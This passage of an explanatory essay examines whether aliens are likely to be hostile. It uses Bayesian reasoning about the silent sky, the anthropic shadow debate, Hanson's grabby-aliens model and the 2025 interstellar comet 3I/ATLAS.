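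The number of civilisations is the upper limit of a theoretical estimate, since nobody has observed any. Together with the 40 billion planets, it implies that only about one habitable planet in 2.5 million has a civilisation. Most of the apparent safety comes from this ratio, which makes a message unlikely to reach anyone, hostile or not, and therefore also unlikely to do any good. If we sent a message to a planet where we had already detected technology, the ratio would no longer apply, and Caballero's method would put the danger at 0.0014 per cent.

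Even the comparison with asteroids fails, because the danger from messaging is given per message and the danger of an impact is given per year. Caballero offers his result as a starting point for an international debate about sending messages. Such a debate would be worth having, but his figure of 18,000 messages should not be used as a safety limit.

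## What the silent sky and Earth's survival show

Friendly and hostile aliens could leave different traces, so observation might show us how they behave, which human history can't. So far nobody has found a trace of either. The Fermi paradox is that spreading through the galaxy looks feasible, yet we see no sign that anyone has done it. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation travelling continuously at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 used similar reasoning to conclude that we are alone. Vidal and colleagues think this goes too far, because hardly anyone has looked systematically for probes or past visits. Even on Earth, objects left more than about four million years ago would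 probably have worn away or sunk with the crust.

### Four explanations for the silence

The simplest explanation for the silent sky is that nobody lives nearby. A second is the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973. It holds that advanced civilisations know about us and deliberately leave us alone, like animals in a reserve. A third is that civilisations are hiding from one another. The fourth is the Berserker hypothesis, that self-copying probes spread between the stars and destroy any civilisation they find. It is named after Fred Saberhagen's novels about killing machines.

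| Explanation | What we should see in the sky | What should have happened to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zoo | Nothing, unless someone breaks the rule | Nothing, though there may be hidden observers |
| Hiding | Almost nothing | Nothing until somebody dangerous notices us |
| Berserkers | At most, brief signals from young civilisations | Destruction long ago if the probes target life, or soon after we invented radio if they target technology |

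All four predict a nearly silent sky, so the silence is only weak evidence for any one of them over the others. The zoo hypothesis works only if every civilisation, and every faction within each, obeys the rule or is unable to break it. The keepers need not be kind, since Lane's Explorers and Defenders would also leave us alone until we became dangerous.

Hiding makes sense for anyone who fears attack. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, give a further reason to hide for civilisations living on ships travelling close to the speed of light. Such ships are easy to destroy, and time passes so slowly on board that a new enemy could arise in what the travellers experience as a short time.

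In his 1983 paper *The Great Silence*, Brin noted that the Berserker hypothesis fits all the facts without requiring life to be rare or interstellar travel to be impractical. Probes released by a single civilisation could keep the whole galaxy quiet by destroying every other civilisation soon after it discovered radio.

Our survival is evidence against the hypothesis. In 2013 Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong concluded that even slowly spreading probes would very probably have reached and destroyed us by now. The probes might ignore animals and wait for technology, but one already in the solar system would have to be waiting for something we haven't done yet, such as launching fast interstellar ships, because it would have picked up our radio signals within hours and we have been transmitting for more than a century.

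### A worked example

Bayes's rule lets us calculate how much the silence should change our minds. We take the probability that we gave each hypothesis beforehand, multiply it by the chance of silence if that hypothesis is true, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

P(hypothesis | silence) = P(silence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(silence).

Suppose we start with a 60 per cent chance that nobody is nearby, a 20 per cent chance that our neighbours are benevolent and a 20 per cent chance that they are hostile. If nobody is nearby, silence is certain. The table shows how observing silence should change these probabilities under three assumptions about how the neighbours behave.

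| Assumption | Chance of silence if benevolent / hostile | Nobody nearby | Benevolent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are equally quiet | 50% / 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Hostile neighbours hide | 30% / 90% | 71.4% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Benevolent neighbours keep a zoo | 90% / 30% | 71.4% | 21.4% | 7.1% |

Silence is evidence for hostility over benevolence only in the second case, where hostile civilisations are more likely than benevolent ones to be silent. Even then, the chance of hostile neighbours rises only from 20 to 21.4 per cent, because silence also makes it more likely that we have no neighbours.

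It is hard to say which case is closest to the truth. A frightened civilisation has reason to hide, but conquerors who settle one planet after another should be easy to notice. Benevolent aliens might be eager to talk, or might avoid contact because they think it would harm us.

These numbers also hold only if we would have noticed any neighbour that wasn't silent. Suppose instead that our searches so far had only a 1 per cent chance of detecting one. In the second case, the chance of hearing nothing would be 99.3 per cent with benevolent neighbours and 99.9 per cent with hostile ones. The probabilities of benevolence and hostility would both stay at about 20 per cent, so the silence could be strong evidence of either only if we had searched far more thoroughly than we have.

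### What our survival is evidence of

Earth's history covers a much longer period than our radio searches. Oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, though levels were low for much of the time since. For at least several hundred million years, a distant astronomer with a good enough telescope could have detected the oxygen and suspected life, yet nobody has wiped out life on Earth.

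This looks like good evidence against aliens who sterilise every living planet they find. Suppose that such aliens reach any given planet at random, once every 100 million years on average. The chance that Earth would escape them for 500 million years is

e^(−5) ≈ 0.007.

If they came only once every ten billion years on average, our chance of surviving would be about 0.95. Our survival is therefore evidence for the lower rate, because it is about 140 times as likely under that rate as under the higher one.

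The argument from Earth's survival doesn't cover aliens who attack only technological species. Our earliest radio signals have travelled little more than 100 light years. If an attacker waited for those signals and lived more than about 60 light years away, even a weapon moving at the speed of light could not have reached us yet. Survival is also no more evidence for benevolent aliens than for an empty galaxy, since Earth would have been left alone in either case.

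### The anthropic shadow

A deeper objection is that only survivors can make this argument. If aliens had sterilised Earth, nobody would be here to notice. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing. They were writing about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but the same reasoning applies to alien attacks.

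In one of their examples, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in each period, and life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Life gets through a period without a catastrophe half the time, and through a period with one 5 per cent of the time. Survivors looking back will therefore find catastrophes in only

0.05/0.55 = 1/11

of past periods. The true rate is 5.5 times as high. If a catastrophe always killed everyone, the survivors would find none at all, however common it was.

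Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation uses the number of catastrophes survivors have found but leaves out the fact that they survived. Life has a 0.25 per cent chance of getting through ten periods if the rate is one in two, but about a 43 per cent chance if it is one in 11. Surviving is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. With a long enough record, the rate that survivors observe is a good estimate of the true one.

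Thomas asks us to imagine Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger from Earth's volcanoes. If she studied Earth's records and saw that life had lasted a long time, she would reasonably infer that deadly eruptions were rare. Jack lives on Earth and has the same records. Thomas thinks Jack should draw the same conclusion, even though he could not have lived to see a deadly eruption, because what he should believe depends on the evidence he has.

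The weak point is how Jill came to study Earth. Thomas himself describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose only people who were still alive. It would be evidence if he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100. In a galaxy with billions of planets, a few might survive even if attacks were common, and only their inhabitants would be around to ask whether aliens are hostile. Earth resembles the centenarians if we think of it as one of those lucky survivors, but the young people if we think of it as a particular planet that aliens could easily have destroyed.

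Thomas has the better argument when the danger is to a single known planet, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom get round the problem by using the date at which Earth formed. They grant that even if catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 1,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a place that had been spared. But if some event regularly destroyed all the planets in a region and stopped new ones from forming, most observers should live on planets that formed early. Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they conclude that such events happen less than once in a billion years. The late date would also be evidence against destroyers who occupy a region for good, but not against raiders who sterilise a planet and move on, because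 life could later start on another planet.

### Grabby aliens

The economist Robin Hanson also uses the date of our arrival, but to estimate how common expansionist civilisations are. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, begin by asking why we are here so early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times as long. If simple matter has to pass through n very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance of finishing within a time T is proportional to

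Tⁿ.

With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, on planets around long-lived stars.

Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that there is a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call grabby, expand in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control and never disappear unless another grabby civilisation replaces them. They will eventually fill the universe, and a civilisation like ours can begin only in a region they haven't reached. The model has three quantities to estimate:

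- **The number of hard steps.** Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. If hard steps are spaced evenly on average, the first gap suggests about 12 of them and the second about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate.
- **How often grabby civilisations begin.** They assume that we could become one within about ten million years, and that our date is typical of when they start.
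- **How fast they expand.** If they expanded slowly, we should see huge altered regions in the sky. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from them does, so few observers ever see them coming.

The faster a civilisation spreads, the less time we would have to see it before it arrived. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it reached us. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years.

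According to Grabby Aliens, the model's website, the best fit is about one such civilisation per million galaxies. Hanson and colleagues estimate that these civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. Even 200 million years is several hundred times the age of our species. If the model is right, these civilisations are no reason to worry about messages we send today.

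A civilisation can be "grabby" in this model without being hostile. Hanson and colleagues argue that individual motives hardly matter, because selection favours whichever groups keep expanding. Settlers might expand out of greed, curiosity or a wish to spread happiness. When two grabby civilisations meet, they might fight or agree on a border. The aliens who eventually reach us would therefore be unusually expansionist, but they could be kind, indifferent or hostile.

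We could meet quiet civilisations, which don't expand in this way, sooner than grabby ones. But we can expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than one in 10,000 quiet civilisations turn grabby. To expect one now, the figure must be below one in ten million, assuming they last a million years. The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb concluded from this that our own chance of becoming grabby is below one in 10,000. Hanson replies in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, on Overcoming Bias, that our chance could be much higher if our galaxy has had no other civilisations.

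The estimated date of our meeting grabby aliens depends heavily on the assumption that they are easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges this assumption by describing machines that spread without harnessing energy on a scale visible from other galaxies. If expansion can be that quiet, we can infer little about its speed from our failure to see it, and the estimate becomes much less secure. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular arcs where territories begin. They also assume that the zoo hypothesis is false, so their model is no evidence against it.

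### 3I/ATLAS

Loeb advised searching instead of "performing theoretical gymnastics with unknown parameters". On 1 July 2025, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third object seen passing through the solar system from interstellar space. Within weeks, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, suggested that it might be a spacecraft, and possibly a hostile one, as the dark forest hypothesis would predict. They called the preprint "largely a pedagogical exercise" and said that 3I/ATLAS was by far most likely a natural object, probably a comet.

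They listed nine considerations in favour of technology. The most striking was that the object would pass unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. They estimated the chance of each alignment and multiplied them:

0.0553 × 0.0397 × 0.0220 ≈ 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. But they chose these planets after seeing the orbit, and there are 56 ways to choose three planets out of eight. "Close" to Venus also meant about 97 million kilometres. A coincidence counts in favour of a spacecraft only if a spacecraft would be more likely to produce it, and nobody knows what route an alien attacker would choose. Even if the route were 1,000 times as likely for a hostile craft as for a comet, and one interstellar object in a million were such a craft, the chance that this was one would be only about one in 1,000.

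Two other considerations were that the object showed no gas and that, without a surrounding cloud to explain its brightness, it had to be about 20 kilometres wide, a size that should be extremely rare. Later observations removed both. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) reports that astronomers have established cometary activity, so much of the early brightness came from dust and gas. The comet is still unusual. *IFU Observations of Comet 3I/ATLAS = C/2025 N1 (ATLAS)* (2026) describes it as rich in carbon dioxide or poor in water ice, with a ratio of nitrogen isotopes twice that of comets from our solar system. Estimates of its age range from at least 7.6 billion years to as much as 12 billion. Formation around another, older star can account for such differences without any technology.

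To their credit, Hibberd and colleagues made testable predictions. They said that the object, or a probe or weapon from it, would most easily reach Earth between 21 November and 5 December 2025. Nobody reported an arrival. They also suggested that the object might brake behind the Sun in October or stop at Jupiter the following spring. ETV Bharat reported in *Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS Was Natural, Not Alien Technology* (2026) that by June 2026 the object was more than 1.3 billion kilometres away and leaving the solar system.

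Astronomers also listened for transmissions from the comet 3I/ATLAS. In July 2025, a SETI Institute team detected nearly 74 million narrow-band signals, filtered them to about 200, and traced those to human technology. In *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025), Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues describe a search on 18 December, the day before the comet's closest approach to Earth. They pointed the telescope at the comet for five minutes, then away from it, and repeated this three times in each of four frequency bands. A signal from the comet should appear only when the telescope points at it. Nine signals passed this test, but all turned out to be human interference. The team could have detected a continuous transmitter of 0.1 watts, about a tenth of the power of a mobile phone.

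The radio searches are evidence against a probe that transmits, but a hostile probe trying to stay hidden would presumably keep its transmitter off. The cometary gas and the failed predictions are better evidence against a hidden probe, unless the gas was a disguise. Hibberd and colleagues mention a Stanisław Lem novel in which a human ship enters another planetary system disguised as a comet. But if a disguised ship would look exactly like a comet, looking like one can't be evidence for a ship, and the idea keeps whatever small probability we gave it at the start.

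Loeb and others have proposed a scale for rating such objects. *The Loeb Scale* (2025) gave 3I/ATLAS a 4, partly because of its supposed size and lack of gas. A 4 means that the object deserves a plan for further tests. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* warns against treating the levels as probabilities that an object is artificial.

The consensus is now that 3I/ATLAS is a natural comet, and Jacobson-Bell and colleagues say there is no evidence that any of the three interstellar objects is anything else. Loeb has called 3I/ATLAS "most likely a comet of natural origin", according to IBTimes UK's *NASA Issues Final Verdict on 3I/ATLAS Comet Following Alien Spaceship Theories*, though he wanted astronomers to monitor it for longer and from several directions before ruling out technology. More monitoring would have helped to detect an occasional transmission, but it would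 not have made the arguments about size and missing gas any stronger, and much of the original case for technology relied on them.
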